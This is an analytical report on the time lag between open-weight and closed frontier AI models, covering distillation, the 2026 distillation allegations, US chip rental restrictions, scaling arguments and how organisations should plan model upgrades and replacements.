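The 15-month estimate already includes the benefit of copying. It assumes that followers get new methods at the same time as leaders, which is roughly true in large part because followers copy. Copying keeps the lag from growing beyond 15 months, but it can't explain why the measured lag is shorter.

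### Training on a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a follower sends questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This helps followers more than leaders, because a leader has no stronger outside model to learn from.

DeepSeek demonstrated this with its own models in January 2025. It assembled about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions by R1, and used them to fine-tune several smaller models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. The examples came to around 4 billion tokens, a tiny amount compared with the trillions used in pretraining. Epoch AI gives the results as percentages:

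| Model | Weights used per token | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (maths problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

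The second column understates how much smaller the Qwen models are, because R1 has 671 billion weights in total. The 32-billion version scored within ten points of R1 on all three tests. The smallest model still did well on MATH but lacked most of R1's ability in science, where guessing alone would score 25%.

Distillation also worked better than giving the small models the same reinforcement learning, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). A small model may rarely find a good solution to a hard problem by trial and error, so reinforcement learning gives it few successes to learn from. Distillation trains it on worked solutions that show the steps.

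Epoch AI estimates that this distillation saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. Such different results make it hard to choose one figure for general ability.

Olmo 3, the fully open model from Ai2, is a broader test. Ai2 trained it partly by distillation, with one sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen3 32B, a model of the same size, which implies roughly a sixfold saving in compute. Epoch AI says Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, claim only to have narrowed the gap. The updated Olmo 3.1 beat Qwen3 32B on seven of 16 tests. Sixfold is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the saving from distillation, especially since Ai2 also improved the training data in other ways.

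OpenAI's smaller models are another clue to how much compute distillation can save. GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer weights than GPT-5, yet people preferred the larger model's answers only about 56% of the time. The smaller model does worse on some benchmarks, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

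### Narrow skills transfer more easily than broad ability

Ettinger and colleagues also tested two models built on Qwen2.5 32B, one with Alibaba's own post-training and the other distilled by DeepSeek. Comparing the two shows what distillation did and didn't improve. The scores differ slightly from those DeepSeek reported because Ai2 ran its own tests.

| Test | What it measures | Alibaba's version | Distilled from R1 |
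|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 15.7 | 70.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 24.1 | 69.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 | Programming | 49.9 | 79.5 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 44.6 | 61.8 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 81.9 | 78.7 |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | General chat | 81.9 | 26.2 |

The distilled model was far better than Alibaba's version at mathematics, logic and programming, slightly worse at recalling facts and following instructions, and much worse at general chat. Alibaba had trained its version for conversation, while DeepSeek's examples were mostly about reasoning, so the low chat score doesn't mean that distillation erased an ability the model already had.

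Reasoning transfers well because a few habits, such as breaking a problem into steps and checking each result, help with thousands of different problems. Facts don't generalise like this, since learning the date of one battle doesn't help a model with the date of another.

Broad ability consists of many separate skills, and a follower needs good questions for each of them. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that getting the questions is often the hardest part. Choosing a teacher is also difficult, because the strongest model isn't always the best one to learn from. The Olmo team had trouble updating its recipe to use stronger teachers.

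### The 2026 allegations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The last column estimates the total tokens by multiplying the number of exchanges by Lambert's estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each.

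| Company | Alleged exchanges | Skills targeted | Tokens, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, replies that avoid censored topics | 1.5–4 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | 34–85 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | 130–325 |

Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. When it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the underlying records, and it has a commercial interest in the dispute.

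In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert accepted the figures but questioned their importance. He expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect on its next model. The alleged exchanges number less than a fifth of the examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. The volume from Moonshot and MiniMax was large enough to improve post-training meaningfully, since Olmo 3's entire fine-tuning set was about 20 billion tokens, but he didn't consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training.

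DeepSeek's results support Lambert's doubts. The company had by far the fewest alleged exchanges, but its V4 Pro, released two months after the allegations, had the shortest lag of any open model in one analysis of Artificial Analysis scores. That doesn't rule out distillation from other companies' models, and OpenAI had earlier accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models.

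In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had advanced independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers pointed out the lack of evidence, and some highlighted technical innovations in Kimi K3 (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time, probably had no effect on K3 because Moonshot unveiled K3 only 38 days after Fable 5 came out.

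Anthropic extended its accusations in September with *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic named seven Chinese labs and linked the largest distillation campaign to Alibaba, according to ThePrint. China's commerce ministry said American officials' accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练* (2026).

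Chinese models occasionally call themselves Claude, which people sometimes cite as another sign of distillation. Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's outputs. Denain and Wu, who mention the same behaviour in Z.ai's GLM-5, consider it weak evidence because the model could have learned it from AI-written text on the web.

Even if every allegation is true, we can't infer from the exchange counts how many months distillation took off the lag. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the data, and nobody has published such a comparison for these models.

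### Why followers still need reinforcement learning

Worked solutions get a model started on a new kind of task, but further improvement usually comes from reinforcement learning. That training has to use the model's own attempts, because another model's attempts may include steps it would almost never take itself.

Followers can also train a model to reason without a teacher model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its V3 base model, with no worked solutions. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added fine-tuning examples when it built R1.

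*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) uses this result to argue that Chinese developers don't depend on American models. A developer without a teacher model can let its own model attempt each problem many times, keep the correct solutions and train on those. It can also hire experts to write solutions, as American companies do. Distillation is cheaper and faster than either method. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* suggests that independent companies would suffer most without it, because large firms such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own.

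Distillation can't replace the practice a model gets in reinforcement learning, so it saves less when reinforcement learning takes up more of the compute. If distillation cuts the compute for all other training to a third, and reinforcement learning accounts for a tenth of the original total, the follower needs 0.9 ÷ 3 + 0.1 = 0.4 of that total, a 2.5-fold reduction. If reinforcement learning accounts for half, the follower needs two thirds, a 1.5-fold reduction. This fits Lambert's view that distillation has mattered less as developers have expanded reinforcement learning.

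### From 15 months to the measured lag

If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three overall, a tenfold compute deficit shrinks to 3.3-fold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, that leaves a lag of about eight months. The next table shows the lag at other rates of progress.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Lag without distillation, in months | Lag if distillation saves a factor of three, in months |
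|---|---|---|
| 2× | 40 | 21 |
| 4× | 20 | 10 |
| 6× | 15 | 8 |
| 9× | 13 | 7 |
| 20× | 9 | 5 |

A lag of eight months agrees with CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro and with the 8 to 10 months that researchers found on private benchmarks. It is twice Epoch AI's average of four months for 2026. At a sixfold gain, a four-month lag would require followers to save a factor of about 5.5 in compute, which is close to the upper limit from Olmo 3.

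Rising compute could account for some of the difference. If leaders and followers both double their training compute every year and distillation still cuts the compute followers need by a factor of three, the lag falls to just under six months. Public benchmarks may also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Leaders don't put all their compute into the models they sell, and they sometimes finish a model months before releasing it. These explanations can overlap, so we can't tell from the lag alone how much each one contributes.

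The most plausible explanation is that followers get nearly the same methods as the leaders by copying them, then use distillation to make up for part of their shortage of compute. Their own inventions probably help too, but there is little sign that followers invent more than the leaders do.

### What it would take to pass the leaders

A student model can outscore its teacher. Lambert gives the example of Claude Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model that was once ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. Anthropic owned both models and kept improving its training between releases, so Sonnet learned from more than Opus's answers.

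A follower that only copies the leaders' methods gets each one after they do. Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, and at the frontier there isn't one. To pass the leaders with a tenth of their compute, a follower would have to invent something they didn't already have that reduces the compute needed by more than a factor of ten.

Advances that large are rare, but the recent move to reasoning models was one. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. OpenAI, which already had far more compute than its followers, made that advance first. If an open developer made the next one and published it, its lead might last only until frontier developers trained a model with the same method.

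## Whether the lag will grow

In 2026, most measurements put the best open models two to ten months behind closed ones. There are four main arguments that the lag will grow. The leaders may add computing power faster than their followers, and may use their own models to speed up their research. Chinese developers are losing access to foreign chips and to the outputs of American models, and companies may stop publishing their best weights. However, extra computing power brings diminishing returns, rich companies have started paying for open models, and some leaders have begun to slow themselves down.

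### Leaders may add compute faster

Compute lengthens the lag only if the ratio of the leaders' compute to their followers' grows. If the leaders always have ten times as much, the lag stays the same. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute between open models and the frontier had grown, though not dramatically. It guessed that the gap in total compute had hardly changed.

However, it also gave reasons why the gap might widen. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and will hold millions of chips. China trails in making advanced chips, and US export controls limit what its companies can buy. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

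The effect on the lag would be gradual. Suppose leaders triple their training compute every year, followers double theirs, and better methods cut the compute that everyone needs sixfold. The leaders' effective compute then grows 18-fold a year and the followers' 12-fold. The lag grows each year by

12 × ln(18 ÷ 12) ÷ ln 18 ≈ 1.7 months

A change of that size would be hard to notice in a single year because the lag at release has varied by more from one model to the next.

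The best argument against a growing lag is that the leaders need enough revenue to justify ever larger investments. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that the gap in compute may shrink if revenue growth falls short. So far revenue has kept up. The leaders also need chips to serve their customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. A company with more customers than it can serve has to choose between using chips for them and using chips for experiments, so its research compute may grow more slowly than its data centres do.

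### The leaders' models may speed up their research

The leading companies can use models that nobody else has, and they have more chips to run them on. In October, for example, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Epoch AI thought in April that the gains from such agents were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing. It expected that to change within a few years, and said the gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in compute didn't.

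Suppose a leader and a follower both gain one point a month, and the follower is four months, and therefore four points, behind. The leader then speeds up to 1.5 points a month, while the follower continues at one.

For the first four months, the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up, so the lag stays at exactly four months. After that, *t* months into the speed-up,

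lag = *t* − (*t* − 4) ÷ 1.5

After a year the lag is 6.7 months, and it keeps growing by four months a year. Copying can offset some or all of this growth. The table gives the lag and the score gap if the follower copies none of the leader's extra progress, copies half of it (and so gains 1.25 points a month), or copies everything four months late.

| Months since the speed-up | Copies none | Copies half | Copies everything, four months late |
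|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 months, 4 points | 4.0 months, 4 points | 4.0 months, 4 points |
| 4 | 4.0 months, 6 points | 3.3 months, 5 points | 4.0 months, 6 points |
| 8 | 5.3 months, 8 points | 4.0 months, 6 points | 4.0 months, 6 points |
| 12 | 6.7 months, 10 points | 4.7 months, 7 points | 4.0 months, 6 points |

A follower that copies half the extra progress shortens its lag at first, because it now improves faster than the leader used to. If it copies all of the extra progress, its lag stays the same, but the score gap still grows by half. The score gap begins widening immediately in all three cases, so it is an earlier warning sign than the lag.

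Followers copied reasoning models within months, which suggests that they can copy a lot. But outsiders have less to work from when a company's research depends on an unreleased model and private software. Fogelson and colleagues accept that such secrecy could substantially slow the progress that followers share in.

Followers can also use AI, including open models that are only months old, in their own research. In the long run, the lag's growth rate depends only on the ratio of the leader's speed to the follower's. If both started at the same speed, and AI then doubled the leader's speed and made the follower a third faster, the ratio would be 1.5 and the lag would eventually grow by four months a year. A large speed-up at OpenAI would therefore lengthen the lag only to the extent that Moonshot and Z.ai couldn't match it.

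### Chips and model outputs are harder to get

US rules already barred companies from selling Nvidia's best chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted these rentals. BIS (2026) described the new rule as a way to stop companies getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries.

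The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the terms. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers customers from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. It applies according to where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

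"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 takes about 4.7 million chip-hours, or eight and a half months on 760 such chips. Developers probably can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run between sites, because the rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one.

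The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Moonshot may have a lot to lose. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training. Stan reports in *White House* (2026) that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

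The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Moonshot has recently published weights about every 100 days, so the six-month figure must refer to releases bigger than updates such as K3.1 Pro.

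If an adopter used only those major releases, and each was two months behind when it came out, the adopter's lag would now grow from two months to eight before each replacement, averaging five. With a year between releases, it would grow to 14 months and average eight. The real increase could be larger, because a developer with fewer chips would probably also be further behind on release day, or smaller, because other companies publish models in the meantime.

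American companies are also making distillation harder. They can check who opens accounts, block traffic that looks like training-data collection, and hide a model's full reasoning. They can also restrict their strongest models to selected customers, so followers have to distill from weaker ones.

One of The Business Times' sources said that increasingly effective safeguards of this kind had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. Z.ai had planned to release it in November, but the chip rule could now push it into early 2027 or later. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), DeepSeek's flagship has also stalled.

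If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs to a third, losing it completely would raise the lag from about eight months to 15, by the same formula that gave those figures for a tenfold compute deficit. That is close to a worst case, because Chinese developers could still learn from answers they have already collected and from each other's open models, and could generate worked solutions with their own models.

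The restrictions may also be less severe than they look. The chip rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027, and the government can grant licences. In the meantime, Z.ai managed to release GLM-5.4 on 23 November by building it on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. If independent tests confirm this, a shortage of chips may set followers back less than Moonshot fears.

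### Companies may stop publishing their best weights

Open models could fall behind even if their developers didn't, because a company can keep its next model closed. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. Alibaba says the model rivals those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Many other people had built on Alibaba's earlier Qwen models.

Meta has repeatedly changed its position on releasing open models. Epoch AI recounts that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in July 2024 called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Meta was later reported to have discussed abandoning its largest open model, Llama 4 Behemoth, in favour of a closed one, and then to be planning to keep its next generation closed. By April 2026 Meta was planning to offer open versions eventually, and by October Lambert was listing Muse Spark Open among models with downloadable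 weights. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1.

The strongest reply is that the lag depends on the best model anyone has published, so nine companies can close their models without affecting it if the tenth keeps up. New publishers have also appeared in the United States. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, and Lambert (2026) discusses Ergo in *Podcast #21* alongside Inkling 2 Small, a new model from the start-up Thinking Machines.

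These models can't yet replace the Chinese ones without increasing the lag, because Ergo is about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index. If Chinese companies stopped publishing models tomorrow, the loss would be gradual, since everyone could keep using K3.1 Pro until an American open model overtook it.

### Extra compute may matter less and less

The best-known argument for convergence comes from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compare a leader that spends more on training every year with a "meek" developer whose budget never changes. They measure both models by their loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

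loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

*C* is effective compute. Better hardware multiplies it by 1.4 a year and better algorithms by 2.8, so even the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. But no amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, and each further improvement takes more compute than the last.

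The table follows two developers that both start with $1,000. The loss and lag come from putting the paper's growth rates into its formula.

| Years | Leader's spending on a run | Meek developer's spending | Difference in loss | Meek developer's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 6 | $2.1 million | $1,000 | 0.17 | 2.9 years |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |

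The difference in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader ends up spending 340,000 times as much. The lag in time, however, never stops growing. The argument therefore implies that being years behind will eventually make little difference to how well a model predicts text.

Whether it will matter much for anything else depends on what people want from the model. Fogelson and colleagues, who include the original paper's three authors, showed in 2026 that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. On a measure without a limit, and with reasonably regular growth, the gap closes only if scores rise more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This double logarithm grows extremely slowly, rising by only 0.08 when compute goes from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

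The length of the tasks a model can complete has no obvious limit. Suppose a leader's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2% per step while a follower's falls from 4% to 0.8%. The leader's advantage on single steps shrinks from 2 percentage points to 0.6. But the longest task the leader can finish half the time grows from 34 steps to 346, while the follower's grows from 17 to 86, so the leader's advantage in task length grows from 17 steps to 260.

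Chess can be measured both ways. The strongest programs can keep improving against each other, but a program on a cheap smartphone already beats the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a stronger program. Writing discharge letters is probably more like playing against people, while defending a network is more like playing against other programs.

Gundlach and colleagues were unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach models skills that aren't in human text. In their data, cheap models had converged with the best ones on a knowledge test, but when the researchers grouped models by size, the gap looked constant or growing. Even if the theory is right, the gap widens before it closes, so an adopter planning for 2027 could easily face a widening gap.

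### Who will pay for open models

Demand for open models is strong. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Fireworks, which hosts such models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

However, a popular model may not earn its developer the money to build the next one, because a permissive licence lets hosting companies sell access without paying the developer. This is partly why Moonshot and Meta now require large hosting companies to sign separate agreements. These agreements don't affect a hospital that runs the model for itself, and they could give developers a reason to keep publishing.

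In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert treated the future of open models as mainly an economic question. He expected Chinese developers to run short of funding first, perhaps by late 2026, with the effects on their models appearing three to nine months later. He also expected governments and companies to find new ways to fund open models, because they won't want to depend on one or two suppliers. He thought bans wouldn't stop open models from being released, because training a model near the frontier is cheap compared with deploying one widely. If the United States banned such models, he argued, another country could train and publish them.

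Amazon can afford to lose money on Ergo for years, which makes it a more secure publisher than a start-up that needs new investors. But Amazon can change its mind, as Meta did.

### If the leaders slow down

A deliberate slowdown by leaders would help followers only if the followers kept making progress. In the earlier example, both sides gain a point a month and the lag is four months. If every leader stopped making progress for six weeks, the score gap would fall from 4 points to 2.5 by the end of the pause. The lag would stay at four months until the follower reached the level at which the leaders had stopped, four months after the pause began, and would then fall to two and a half months.

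Nothing that complete has happened, and Anthropic has delayed only its own pretraining. Its 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research is more relevant, because it directly slows the use of AI to speed up AI research. Requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes, would weaken one of the main reasons to expect the lag to grow, provided followers didn't have to wait too.

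Delaying releases, by contrast, may leave followers further behind than before when the leader releases a model, because they can't distil it until they can query it.

### What Lambert and Epoch AI expect

In February 2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) put the lag at about six months. Lambert thought it would by far most likely remain between six and nine months. He was surprised that the leaders' much greater resources hadn't produced a wider gap, and suggested that diminishing returns to compute might explain this. He expected open models to stay closest in coding, where developers have plenty of public code to train on and can check results automatically.

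By the middle of the year Lambert expected American closed developers to pull clearly ahead, even though open models were still doing well on benchmarks. He thinks open developers will keep up on established tests and in repetitive automated work but fall behind as assistants to professionals who bring them new problems all day. OpenAI and Anthropic can see how people use their coding agents and train on that experience. Cursor does something similar with a fork of an open model, but it sells the result instead of publishing it.

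The evidence since then only partly supports Lambert. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out, a lag well below Lambert's range. The lag of eight to ten months that researchers found on private benchmarks fits his view better. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert (2026) stresses how uncertain both he and Epoch AI's Denain are about where AI is heading.

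Epoch AI's April analysis describes the lag of open models as roughly constant and names compute as the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese AI was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, but was less certain about later years, when China may make more of its own chips. It also mentioned renting chips through the cloud as one way for Chinese developers to keep up, which the November rule has since made much harder.

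General tests as of early December do not show that the lag has started to grow. But the new restrictions mostly affect models that developers have yet to train, and the best American alternative is still about six months behind. The lag therefore seems more likely to grow somewhat than to shrink by the end of 2027. A large increase would probably require several of these pressures at once, such as a severe chip shortage in China together with faster research at the leading American companies.

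### Signs to watch for in 2027

The score gap should change before the lag does. If the gap widens over several releases on the same index while the lag stays at three or four months, the leaders are probably speeding up and the lag will grow later. Private tests and long tasks are the best places to look for a widening gap, because open developers have done well on familiar benchmarks even when they trailed elsewhere.

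Moonshot's next release will show little about the chip rule's effect, because at the company's recent pace it would publish new weights around 12 February, before existing data centres reach their licensing deadline. Its releases in the second half of 2027 will be more informative. If Moonshot is still releasing major models every six months then, it has either kept its overseas chips or learned to manage without them.

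The effect of the measures against distillation will be easiest to see when a leader withholds a strong model from the public. If an open model matches it within a few months anyway, followers don't need the leader's answers as much as the American companies believe. If open models catch up only after the leader releases it, distillation probably matters a lot.

Comparing the best closed Chinese model with the best open one would help show whether a growing lag comes from a shortage of chips or a change in publishing policy. If closed models such as Qwen4-Max keep pace with the American leaders while open models fall behind, Chinese companies can still build strong models but have stopped sharing them. If their closed models fall behind too, the more likely causes are a lack of chips, weaker access to American models, or faster research at the leading companies.

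## Choosing between a fixed copy, the next open release and a closed service

An adopter can do little about the gap between the best open and closed models, but its own testing and upgrade schedule can matter more. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro three months behind in December 2026. An organisation that tests such a model for two months and then uses it for a year will be more than three months behind throughout that year.

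### A formula for the average lag

Suppose the best open model is *L* months behind the frontier when an adopter chooses it. Testing takes *V* months, and the adopter upgrades every *U* months. The model is *L* + *V* months behind when it enters service. Its lag then grows by a month every month, reaching *L* + *V* + *U* when the next model replaces it. The average is halfway between the two:

average lag = *L* + *V* + *U*/2

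If *L* is 3 months, *V* is 2 and *U* is 12, the lag runs from 5 to 17 months and averages 11. Only 3 of those 11 months come from the open model's own lag. The formula also works for closed models, where a customer who picks the best one starts with an *L* of zero.

| Policy | *L* | *V* | *U* | Lag in service | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best open model, upgraded yearly | 3 | 2 | 12 | 5 to 17 | 11 |
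| Best open model, every six months | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 to 11 | 8 |
| Best open model, every four months | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 to 9 | 7 |
| Best American open model, yearly | 6 | 2 | 12 | 8 to 20 | 14 |
| Best closed model, yearly | 0 | 2 | 12 | 2 to 14 | 8 |
| Best closed model, every four months | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 to 6 | 4 |

A user who upgrades an open model twice a year is on average as close to the frontier as one who upgrades a closed model once a year.

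The table assumes that *L* is the same at every upgrade, that each new model passes its tests, and that testing starts two months before the switch. It also assumes that a better open model is always available in time. How fast frontier models improve doesn't affect the result, because the lag is measured in time rather than ability.

The right value of *L* depends on when the adopter chooses a model. K3.1 Pro's lag, for example, grew from two months to three in the month after its weights came out. An adopter that chooses every January, regardless of what has just come out, should use the lag on a typical day. Epoch AI's average for early 2026 was four months, and using that figure would raise the yearly upgrader's average from 11 months to 12.

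### Which delay is cheapest to cut

An adopter can reduce *L* only by switching to a closed model or paying for its own training. Upgrading more often is usually much cheaper. Each additional upgrade requires another round of testing, and the second in a year is clearly the most worthwhile. With *n* upgrades a year, *U*/2 equals 6/*n* months, so the second cuts the average lag by three months, the third by one month and the fourth by half a month.

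After that, faster testing helps more. Cutting *V* from two months to one saves a full month no matter how often the adopter upgrades, and it makes every upgrade cheaper. But an adopter that shortens *V* by skipping tests may put a worse model into service.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a quicker way to test replacement models. The team works at Verint, which sells customer-service software, and had to replace the model behind a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They first rejected models that couldn't produce the format their software needed, then used another model to score the remaining candidates' answers.

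On Verint's own test questions, the automatic scorer accepted about 90% of right answers but also about 37% of wrong ones. At those rates, a new model that answers ten more questions in a hundred correctly would appear to gain only about five points. Three people graded a sample of 146 answers by hand, and the team used their grades to estimate the scorer's error rates and correct for them. The company needs to do this grading only once for each set of test questions, so the next upgrade should take less work.

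Systems that use a model several times per request take longer to test. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a business application that checks a question for safety, classifies it, rewrites it, answers it and formats the answer. A new model can behave differently at any of these steps, so the adopter has to check them all.

### Fixed standards and contests

Verint's system helps call-centre staff answer customers' questions from a supplied set of documents. Its old model, Claude 3 Haiku, was released in March 2024 and was still good enough. Verint had to replace it only because it was approaching retirement.

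Verint chose Qwen3-32B, an open model about a year old when the paper appeared, as its main replacement for an earlier Haiku model. Qwen3-32B got roughly 10 percentage points more of Verint's own questions right than that model had (90% interval 4 to 16) and was in the lowest price tier. Claude 4.5 Haiku did slightly better, but it cost more and wasn't available in most of the regions Verint needed.

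This task has a fixed standard, so once a model can answer the questions reliably, a better one adds little, and further progress helps mainly by lowering the price. In Interconnects, Lambert expects open models to spread in this kind of repetitive automation.

When a model is used against rivals, however, it becomes less useful as they get better ones. Software companies often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, so attackers can study the fix to find the hole. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A defender's model may still pass every test it passed last year but be too slow to find and close such holes before attackers exploit them.

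Suppose a new open model comes out every four months and attackers switch to each one on release day, without testing it. Their average lag is *L* + 2 months. A defender who tests for two months and upgrades once a year has an average lag of *L* + 8 months, which is six months behind the attackers for any value of *L*.

A closed model may not solve the problem for a defender who upgrades this slowly, because that defender averages eight months behind the frontier. Open models have recently been only about four to seven months behind in hacking, so attackers who download the newest one may well have the better model.

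An adopter can tell the two kinds of work apart by asking whether a task would get harder if everyone else had a better model. Writing a hospital's discharge letters wouldn't get harder, but defending the hospital against ransomware would.

### Control, privacy and permanence

| | Frozen snapshot | Next open release | Closed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides when the model changes | The adopter | The adopter, within what developers publish | The provider |
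| Where the data goes | Nowhere, if the adopter runs the model itself | Nowhere, if the adopter runs the model itself | To the provider or its host |
| Main costs | Hardware and staff | Hardware, staff and testing each release | Fees, and testing each replacement |
| How long a version lasts | As long as the adopter can run it | As long as the adopter can run it | Often 14 to 21 months |
| Lag | Grows without limit | Falls at each upgrade | Falls at each upgrade |

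The privacy advantage depends on who runs the model. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that on the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers. An adopter that rents K3 from one of them still sends its data to another company, but it can switch hosts without changing models.

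Closed services also have some advantages in handling sensitive data. According to Mozilla, they come by default with security certification, support for American health-privacy rules and agreements not to retain data. A hospital that runs its own model has to arrange its own security and prove that it complies with the rules.

### When providers retire a model

Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It also gives each current model an earliest retirement date, typically a year after release. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027. Amazon's Bedrock service and one of Google's cloud services set their own dates for Claude models, so how long a model stays available can depend on where a customer rents it.

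OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months' notice for specialised ones, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. It may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice.

| Model | Notice in days | Time from release to shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 | 14 months |
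| GPT-5 | 183 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 182 | 17 months |
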